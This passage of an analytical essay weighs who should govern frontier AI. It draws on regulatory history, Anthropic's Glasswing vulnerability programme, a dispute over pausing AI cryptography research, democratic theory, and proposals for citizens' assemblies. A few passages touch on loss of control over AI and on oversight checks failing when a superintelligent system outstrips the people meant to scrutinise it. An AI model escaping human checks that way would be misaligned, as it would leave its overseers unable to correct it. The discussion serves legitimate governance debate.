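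Relaxing the rules could look like capture, since many of the scientists who advised on them wanted to do the experiments. In *Molecular Politics*, the historian Susan Wright gives considerable weight to pressure from researchers and the new biotechnology companies. The exempted experiments have caused no known outbreak, which supports the committee's judgement but doesn't show why it acted. The evidence also favoured what the committee's scientists already wanted, so nobody knows whether it would have tightened the rules as readily if the mice had fallen ill.

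### Which features went with which failure

| Gatekeeper | Outcome | Feature that went with it |
|---|---|---|
| NASD before 1996 | Capture: dealers kept trading costs high | Members policed their own prices |
| Atomic Energy Commission | Suspected leniency towards builders | One body promoted and licensed the industry |
| NRC | Some excess caution, of uncertain size | Blame for accidents but not for lost benefits |
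| FDA after 1962 | Fewer new drugs, and protection from some bad ones | Silence no longer meant approval, and reviews often ran long |
| FDA after 1992 | Faster access, with possible safety problems | Deadlines, and fees that paid for more reviewers |
| Recombinant-DNA committee | Early delay, then quick relaxation | Graded rules that it could revise as experiments came in |

These are a handful of arrangements in one country, and other things changed along with their rules, but the pattern is plausible. Capture appeared where insiders judged conduct that made them money, while a regulator became too cautious when it was blamed for one kind of mistake and not the other. An AI standards body with developers on its board would therefore risk capture, and an office that answered only for catastrophes would risk excess caution. A public majority on the board would do little to reduce excess caution,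 because public members also get blamed for disasters.

Thomas wants start-ups that develop frontier models to have a say in the rules, and expects the cost of taking part to be tiny compared with what they spend on computing power. That is probably true of anyone who can afford to train such a model, but it would not help a small firm that adapts someone else's model and has to pay for its own tests.

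### What the vetted-partner programme achieved

Anthropic gives its Project Glasswing partners early access to Mythos. It also scans open-source software itself, reports flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain it, and publishes a ledger of the results. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) reports a critical review of that ledger by the security firm VulnCheck. Seven months into the programme, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, so about 4% of the reported flaws were recorded as fixed.

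According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), outside reviewers had checked only 6,376 of the model's 37,966 candidates by November 2, and confirmed 94.2% of those they checked. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic blamed the backlog on a shortage of people to validate the findings.

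The gap between candidate vulnerabilities and fixes was widening. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidates since September but only 15 fixes. Another 1,654 entries were duplicates. Anthropic's newer scanning service leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities.

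However, the ledger probably lags behind the repairs. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, observed that Anthropic published it in May and then did not update it until about the start of September. By November 30 the company was reporting 629 confirmed patches, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Maintainers could have written 412 patches in four weeks, but Anthropic more likely confirmed many older ones.

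A larger problem is that the ledger leaves out most of the partners' work. As KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains, a flaw that Microsoft or Cisco finds in its own software and quietly repairs never appears there. The count of 217 measures Anthropic's open-source work, and the results of restricted access inside the partner companies are mostly unknown. Anthropic's own experience hints that they could be much better. It says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, where it does not have to wait for an outside volunteer, though many of those issues may have been minor.

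The results also cannot show what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April, so the low number of fixes does not establish whether restricting access slowed repairs. Open access would have let thousands of excluded companies scan and repair their own code, which might have produced far more fixes. It would also have sent overworked volunteers more reports, many of them duplicates, and let attackers search the same code.

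A fair test of whether the gatekeeper helped would need to compare organisations that had access with similar ones that didn't yet. This is possible because Anthropic admitted some partners in April and others in June. Researchers could measure how quickly each organisation repaired serious flaws and how often attackers got in, but the companies would have to share records that they normally keep private. Until somebody does this, the programme is evidence that repair is slower than discovery, but provides little evidence about the gatekeeper's effect.

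### The December dispute over cryptography

In July, Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described new attacks that Mythos had helped the company's researchers find. One was against HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another was against a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought the timing could hardly be better, because the world was already replacing old encryption with "post-quantum" methods designed to withstand quantum computers. If AI could break a new method, it was best, in his view, to find out before everyone adopted it.

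Later findings were treated very differently. On December 2 the NSA urged organisations responsible for national security systems to speed up that replacement. Within days, newspapers reported that it had also asked AI companies to pause their research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused theirs. One said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October.

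The same people said the NSA was considering rules under which industry researchers would need US security clearances for sensitive work, the agency would see significant findings first, and companies would limit customers' ability to look for weaknesses. One source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own results.

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that unreleased models had helped them find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but said there was no immediate threat to the public and no effect on the government's post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They did not announce or deny a pause in the statement. On December 8 the NSA disputed the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The evidence that a request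 was made therefore comes from unnamed sources, though several news organisations found such sources.

In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, welcomes coordination between the laboratories, security agencies and researchers, and thinks they may need time to repair deployed systems before they disclose a weakness. But she objects to slowing the research itself, because cryptographers trust a system only after many skilled people have tried and failed to break it, and because no government can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay in one country. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on this commercial interest.

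Her distinction is useful, but the strongest reply to it is that spies can steal a discovery even if a company never publishes it. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the laboratories' work. Pausing research leaves less to steal, so a short pause is reasonable while a laboratory improves its security. The risk of theft is a weaker reason for a long pause, because Chinese researchers can make the same discoveries themselves. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind.

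The NSA also has its own interests, since it both protects American communications and breaks other people's, so it may gain from a weakness that stays secret. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) describes two earlier episodes. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, which would have let the government hold keys to encrypted conversations, but the computer scientist Matt Blaze then found a serious flaw in it. In 2013 leaked documents revealed that the NSA had secretly influenced a federal standard for generating cryptographic keys to undermine it. The government's standards institute later withdrew the algorithm.

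Researchers outside the government spotted both weaknesses. Blaze found the first, and in 2007, six years before the leak, the cryptographers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson publicly pointed out that the second could contain a back door. Under the reported rules, fewer outsiders could do such work. Sam Altman of OpenAI nevertheless defends the government's right to decide who sees such work, calling encryption "a little bit of special case". The agency knows things about foreign codebreakers that no company can know, which is a reason to consult it, but someone without a codebreaking mission could still make the final decision.

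### When delay is worth its cost

Defenders of expert stewardship can accept most of this history and still prefer a slow gatekeeper for the most dangerous capabilities. They argue that a developer can release a wrongly delayed model the next year, but no one can undo the deaths if a wrongly approved model helps someone start a pandemic. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a choice is irreversible and more information is coming, waiting has a value of its own, even for someone who is indifferent to risk.

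Suppose a new model would bring benefits worth $2 billion a month, and a six-month delay would lose all $12 billion. Suppose also that release carries a 2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, and that the delay would halve that chance. Waiting would save $10 billion on average, less than the $12 billion it would cost. If the original chance were 3%, waiting would save $15 billion and be worthwhile. The decision depends on a probability that nobody can measure well, so honest experts can disagree about whether to wait.

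The drug and reactor cases show a weakness in this reply, because delay can also do irreversible harm. A patient can die while the FDA reviews a drug that would have cured them, and someone's lungs can fail because a coal plant stayed open while a reactor awaited approval. The stewards' argument works best when the possible disaster is much larger than any harm from delay, as with a pandemic or the loss of control over AI. For a model that might merely increase fraud, the ordinary harm from waiting could easily be greater.

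A delay also has to accomplish something. The biologists of the 1970s used theirs to run experiments, from which they learned which rules to drop. In the cryptography dispute, a delay could give organisations time to change their encryption. That matters because adversaries are already collecting encrypted data, and nobody can take back a message once it has been recorded. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027, though many organisations will take longer. A pause tied to replacing the most important systems would give defenders a definite benefit. But if it also stopped researchers from testing the new encryption, they might discover its flaws only after everyone had switched.

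## Who has the right to decide?

Even if an expert board avoided both capture and excess caution, the people it governed could still ask why these experts get to choose how much danger everyone else must accept. In an interview published in October, Sam Altman said the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. He may be right, but knowing how to build AI does not settle who should decide. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice, and cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured a pause in development to put safeguards in place.

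### Dahl's case against guardians

In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1985) tests democracy against what he considered its hardest subject, nuclear weapons. He examines guardianship, the idea that an elite with superior knowledge and character should rule. Plato gave the idea its classic form, and Dahl finds versions of it in Confucius and in Lenin's doctrine of the vanguard party. He does not reject it just because tyrants have abused it, since democracy would fail that test too. Nuclear strategy is extremely complex, a mistake could kill millions, and most voters have never studied it; much the same is true of frontier AI.

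Dahl replies that technical knowledge is only part of what guardians would need. They would also have to answer moral questions, such as whether a country may threaten to kill civilians to prevent a war, whether it should retaliate if the threat fails and retaliation would achieve only revenge, and when surrender would be better than fighting on. Dahl sees no reason to think nuclear planners answer such questions better than other people, and suspects that their work might dull their moral sense.

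Even the technical judgement of American nuclear planners was less reliable than it looked. They decided to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, although many critics predicted from common sense that the Soviet Union would do the same. The Soviet Union did, which made arms control harder, and by the time of Dahl's lecture the Pentagon was suggesting a return to single warheads.

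Dahl argues that experts lose most of their advantage when a decision combines uncertainty with a conflict between values. He imagines one strategy that will probably prevent war but would kill almost every American if it failed, and another that is more likely to fail but would then kill about a quarter of them. If the chances of failure are 1% and 4%, the expected number of deaths is about the same, and a general is no better qualified than a nurse to say which risk is worse. A board faces a similar choice when it decides whether to release a useful model now or wait for more safety tests.

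Guardians would also need the virtue to put the public good before their own. Nobody can verify this in advance, and power may corrupt even those who were virtuous when appointed. Dahl knew of no satisfactory way to identify, recruit and train such people, or to remove those who turned out badly. Democracies routinely delegate power to experts but can take it back, whereas a public ruled by guardians could recover its authority only by revolution.

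Because of this distinction, Dahl's argument counts heavily against a monopoly AI developer that nobody could stop, but much less against a standards board that Congress created and could abolish.

Dahl also thought democracy was safer, because he considered an imperfect dictatorship far worse than an imperfect democracy. A defender of guardians could answer that this assumes voters will survive their mistakes. If a badly governed AI could kill everyone, the worst democratic outcome would be as bad as the worst authoritarian one. Dahl's last argument, which does not depend on outcomes, is that even under ideal guardians, only the guardians would be free to help make the laws they lived under.

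### What makes an expert the boss

The philosopher David Estlund calls inferring a right to rule from superior knowledge the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know that a patient would live longer without alcohol, but that does not entitle her to stop him drinking. In Estlund's view, political power needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. In AI, for example, respected researchers give very different estimates of the risk of catastrophe. If one camp chose the whole board, the other would have little reason to regard it as neutral.

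Jason Brennan, who defends rule by the competent in *Against Democracy* (2016), can accept Estlund's point. He argues that incompetence disqualifies people from power, which is a weaker claim than saying that expertise entitles experts to it. Nobody should enforce a conviction by a jury that ignored the evidence, and Brennan thinks an ignorant electorate wrongs its citizens in a similar way. One remedy he considers is a council of well-informed people that could veto laws but not make them. An AI board that could only block releases would have roughly this power.

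Brennan's council still needs someone to decide who counts as competent, which brings back the disagreement that worried Estlund. A veto can also do harm, because delay can cause deaths. The Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore also rejects Brennan's premise, arguing that a large group whose members think in different ways can reach better decisions than a few experts.

Philip Pettit holds that even a kind master makes people unfree. He asks whether the governed can effectively contest a decision. They need not win every time, but someone who loses should be able to attribute the result to bad luck in a fair process rather than to the will of a person nobody can challenge.

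These arguments suggest three practical questions about each design.

| Design | Can the people affected remove those in charge? | Must those in charge give reasons? | Can people leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC's single project | The proposal has no procedure for it | The proposal sets no such duty | No, the project has no legal rival |
| Thomas's standards body | Indirectly, by electing a Congress that changes the law | Yes, and developers can appeal to a court | Developers cannot |
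| Company with trustees | No | No | Customers can |
| Partnership of states | Citizens can vote out their own government, if it is a democracy | It depends on the treaty | States can, but may lose access to the model |
| Network of evaluators | Only through the governments that run some of them | Evaluators should explain their methods, but developers need not explain a release | Developers can choose another evaluator |
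| Community-run systems | Yes, through the local board | Yes, with records of sources and a route of appeal | Yes, with their data |

Community-run systems do best on all three questions but have the least power over frontier models. The last column is less important than it looks, because leaving mainly protects customers. Someone who dislikes a company's privacy policy can switch to another chatbot, but switching won't protect them from a pandemic. For catastrophic risks, the public has to rely on being able to remove decision-makers and on hearing their reasons.

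Secrecy makes those reasons hard to get. In its June directive against Anthropic, for instance, the government did not explain what it was worried about. British courts sometimes use security-cleared lawyers who can challenge secret evidence on behalf of someone who is not allowed to see it. A similar advocate for the public could examine a decision to withhold or release a model without publishing the dangerous details.

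### How existing institutions do on Rost's six tests

Tony Rost, who directs an organisation that studies how to govern advanced AI, combines these concerns with several others. His *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) sets six conditions for any authority. He tests each one on a different institution and gives a verdict in words rather than numerical scores.

| Condition | What it asks | Institution | Finding |
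|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the justification for its power? | COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending for American judges | Partly fails. Its maker kept the method secret, and a court allowed it only as advice, with warnings |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself, and can anyone punish failure? | Central banks | Largely passes. They publish minutes and testify to legislatures, which can influence appointments |
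| Corrigibility | Can the public correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators and modern emergency powers | Strained. Cincinnatus resigned after 16 days, but modern emergency powers tend to persist |
| Non-domination | Can the governed contest its decisions? | European Commission | Some domination remains, because formal checks have not produced enough political contest |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels cannot? | The European Union's "yellow card" | Weak. National parliaments can force a review of a proposal but cannot block it |
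| Resilience | Can the wider system survive its failure? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Improved, but the new international board cannot enforce its standards |

Because each institution faced only one test, the results do not show which is best overall. COMPAS is also software, not an institution. But the table helps explain why central banks are an attractive model for an AI board. Outsiders may not understand a bank's economic models, but they can see whether inflation is near its target.

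An AI board would find it harder to earn trust this way. Suppose a good board keeps the risk of catastrophe to 0.1% a year and a bad one allows 1%. The good board has a 99% chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ten years, and the bad one has a 90% chance. The public would therefore learn very little from a safe decade about which kind of board it had. People would have to judge the board on near misses, independent tests and the quality of its reasoning.

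Rost then imagines giving a superintelligent AI a limited public role, such as checking compliance with a treaty. People could override it and would have to renew its mandate periodically. Even assuming that the AI tries to do its job, he finds structural failures on four of the six conditions: legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience. Better institutions might fix the problems with subsidiarity and resilience. For legitimacy and non-domination, he thinks political theorists would need new ideas about what it means to justify a decision to people who cannot follow it, or for those people to contest it.

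His most useful argument is that several safeguards could fail together. People can easily question a central bank even if it is hard to understand, and politicians can replace its leaders if its answers are poor. When the governor is far more capable than the governed, these checks stop being independent. Citizens must be able to evaluate its decisions to accept its reasons, hold it to account or contest what it does, so all these checks weaken at once if they lose that ability.

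Rost acknowledges the objection that his result is circular because he took the conditions from theories that already require rulers to be understandable. He replies that existing institutions had mixed results on the conditions, so he didn't design them to fail every institution. That doesn't fully answer the objection, since a test can distinguish between human institutions and still be impossible for a superintelligent one to pass. But the objection doesn't defeat the argument about shared failure, which relies only on the premise that the checks depend on the same ability.

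None of the main designs would put an AI in charge, and human experts are not beyond other people's understanding in this way. The problem could still arise gradually. A board might use AI to evaluate models that its staff no longer understood, and then approve whatever the AI recommended. Rost suggests having several systems check one another and confining them to areas where people can judge the results. Having systems check one another would help only if they did not share blind spots.

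### Landemore's assembly on the pace of AI

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay by Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026), proposes giving ordinary people a direct part in the decision through a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the laboratories and national governments. The essay was published on September 23, eleven days after Dario Amodei called for slower progress and Altman agreed within hours. Landemore and Tang argue that such agreement will not stop the race, because neither the companies nor the American and Chinese governments want to slow down first.

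The problem has been compared to a stag hunt. Hunters who stay together can catch a stag and feed everyone for days, but if one leaves to chase a hare, the stag escapes. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter would chase a hare only for fear that another hunter will leave.

Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each of six developers, racing is worth 4 whatever the others do, and slowing down while anyone else races is worth nothing. A developer should slow down only if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that all five rivals will too. If it thinks each rival has an independent 80% chance of slowing down, the chance that all five do is only 33%, so it races. If better monitoring raises its estimate for each rival to 90%, the chance that all five do is 59%, so it slows down.

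Landemore and Tang therefore want assurance instead of coercion, which requires verification and a witness that every party believes. Evaluators with access to the laboratories could do some of the verification. But a rival government has little reason to trust evaluators who are brought in by the companies and use the companies' own definitions of risk.

The argument depends on whether AI development is a stag hunt. If a government thought racing alone would be worth 15, because it would gain lasting military dominance, it would want to race even if it were certain everyone else would slow down. Monitoring could expose the cheating but would not remove the reason for it. Landemore and Tang answer that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader, but this will not persuade a government that expects to control superintelligence.

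**Selection.** Citizens' assemblies usually choose their members by lottery. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) argues for using this method for AI. A global climate assembly in 2021 showed one way to do it worldwide. Its organisers picked places at random, giving densely populated areas a higher chance, recruited candidates nearby, and held a second lottery to choose 100 people who roughly matched the world's population. Such an assembly would have about 17 or 18 members each from India and China and about four from the United States.

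A sample of 100 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so a 55–45 vote would not reliably show what humanity would want after the same deliberation. Members from authoritarian countries might also be afraid to disagree with their governments. Patel and Wilson, two advocates of such bodies, report in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (2025) that a permanent global assembly is being set up, with climate as its first subject.

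**Mandate.** An assembly suits only some of the tasks involved in setting the pace of AI. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, thinks assemblies are good at deciding which values matter and how much risk to accept, and at reviewing later whether officials acted legitimately. They are poorly placed to diagnose a technical incident, which requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes dangerous information. An assembly might decide, for example, that developers should pause for three months whenever a model passes a certain test of its ability to help make biological weapons. Evaluators would run the test and officials would order the pause. Citizens would thus decide the moral question and experts most of the technical one, much as Dahl's argument recommends.

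A narrower American proposal, Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, would have a representative council of 100 people select three "constitutions", documents that set out how an AI model should behave. Members would serve for two years after three months of training. They would choose from existing drafts, some written by the laboratories, so whoever assembled the list would limit what the council could decide.

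**Enforcement.** An assembly has no police and no chips to withhold. In August, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* described a related plan for a global AI constitution that would work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners could cite it against anyone who broke it. Countries and companies that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and to chips on favourable terms. Only the governments and companies that control the research and chips could impose this penalty, so the assembly would depend on some of the actors it was meant to restrain.

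National assemblies have had the same difficulty even with government backing. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention "without a filter", then rejected three of the 149 and weakened others. Taiwan's assembly on false information at least advised a government that was ready to legislate. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises the focus on temporary assemblies and calls for more attention to lasting democratic publics. Parties, unions and campaigns can keep pressing a demand for years after an assembly has ended.

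**Speed.** The French convention met for almost nine months, from October 2019 to June 2020. AI can change a great deal in that time, as Britain's cyber tests showed between April and December 2026. The 40 members of a citizens' assembly on AI also thought the technology might be moving too fast for politics (EPFL, 2025). In September, three state legislators from New York and Illinois asked the laboratories to negotiate a pacing agreement themselves, with independent verification, because they thought government would probably be too slow (Bores, Gounardes and Didech, 2026).

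Landemore's August plan answers this objection in three stages. First, AI systems would consult people around the world and produce a draft within months. Groups would then deliberate online. Finally, national assemblies and then a global assembly could amend or replace the result. The first stage is technically plausible, since Anthropic has used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 of its users in one week. But the companies whose power is in dispute would be asking the questions and summarising the answers. Landemore admits that models can misrepresent opinion, citing an Economist investigation which found that models' values were often more extreme than those of the average person in any of the 88 countries surveyed.

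Xiyue's answer to the speed objection is more convincing. People's views about acceptable risk change more slowly than models do, so an assembly could set limits in advance and let officials act quickly within them. This works less well for dangers that nobody foresaw. For example, a rule about biological weapons would not have helped officials decide what to do when a model broke a form of encryption.

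Estlund's question also applies to an assembly, since 100 strangers have no more obvious right to decide than 100 experts. Defenders of an assembly can reply that everyone had a similar chance of being chosen, unlike with an expert board, and that its members soon return to ordinary life. But people outside the assembly could not remove its members, and they could vote against its decision only if a referendum followed, which Landemore recommends where possible. Dahl suggested a more modest role in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). About a thousand randomly chosen citizens would study an issue for perhaps a year and announce their conclusions, while elected legislatures kept their powers.

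### When local democracy endangers outsiders

A community can make a decision fairly and still harm people who had no vote. Suppose a country of 10 million people holds a referendum on releasing a powerful model. Release would bring each citizen $1,000 but carry a 0.1% chance of a pandemic that killed 1% of the world's population. Each voter would face a one in 100,000 chance of death in return for $1,000, which many people would consider a good bargain. Everyone else in the world would bear the same risk and receive nothing. Of the roughly 82,000 expected deaths, only about 100 would be in the country that voted.

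Even if every vote were free and well informed, the decision would still fail Pettit's test for the foreigners it affects, because they could not contest it. A referendum in the United States would have the same defect. The argument for local control is therefore strongest when the effects stay local, such as when a historical society sets the rules for answering questions from its archive.

Giving every foreign government a veto would go too far the other way, since the most cautious or self-interested government could block any model. A global assembly would give people abroad a voice without a veto. A country could also reserve some seats in its own assembly for randomly chosen foreigners, or promise to compensate people abroad whom its models harmed. Compensation would work for fraud or a computer failure, but no country could afford to compensate everyone harmed by a pandemic.
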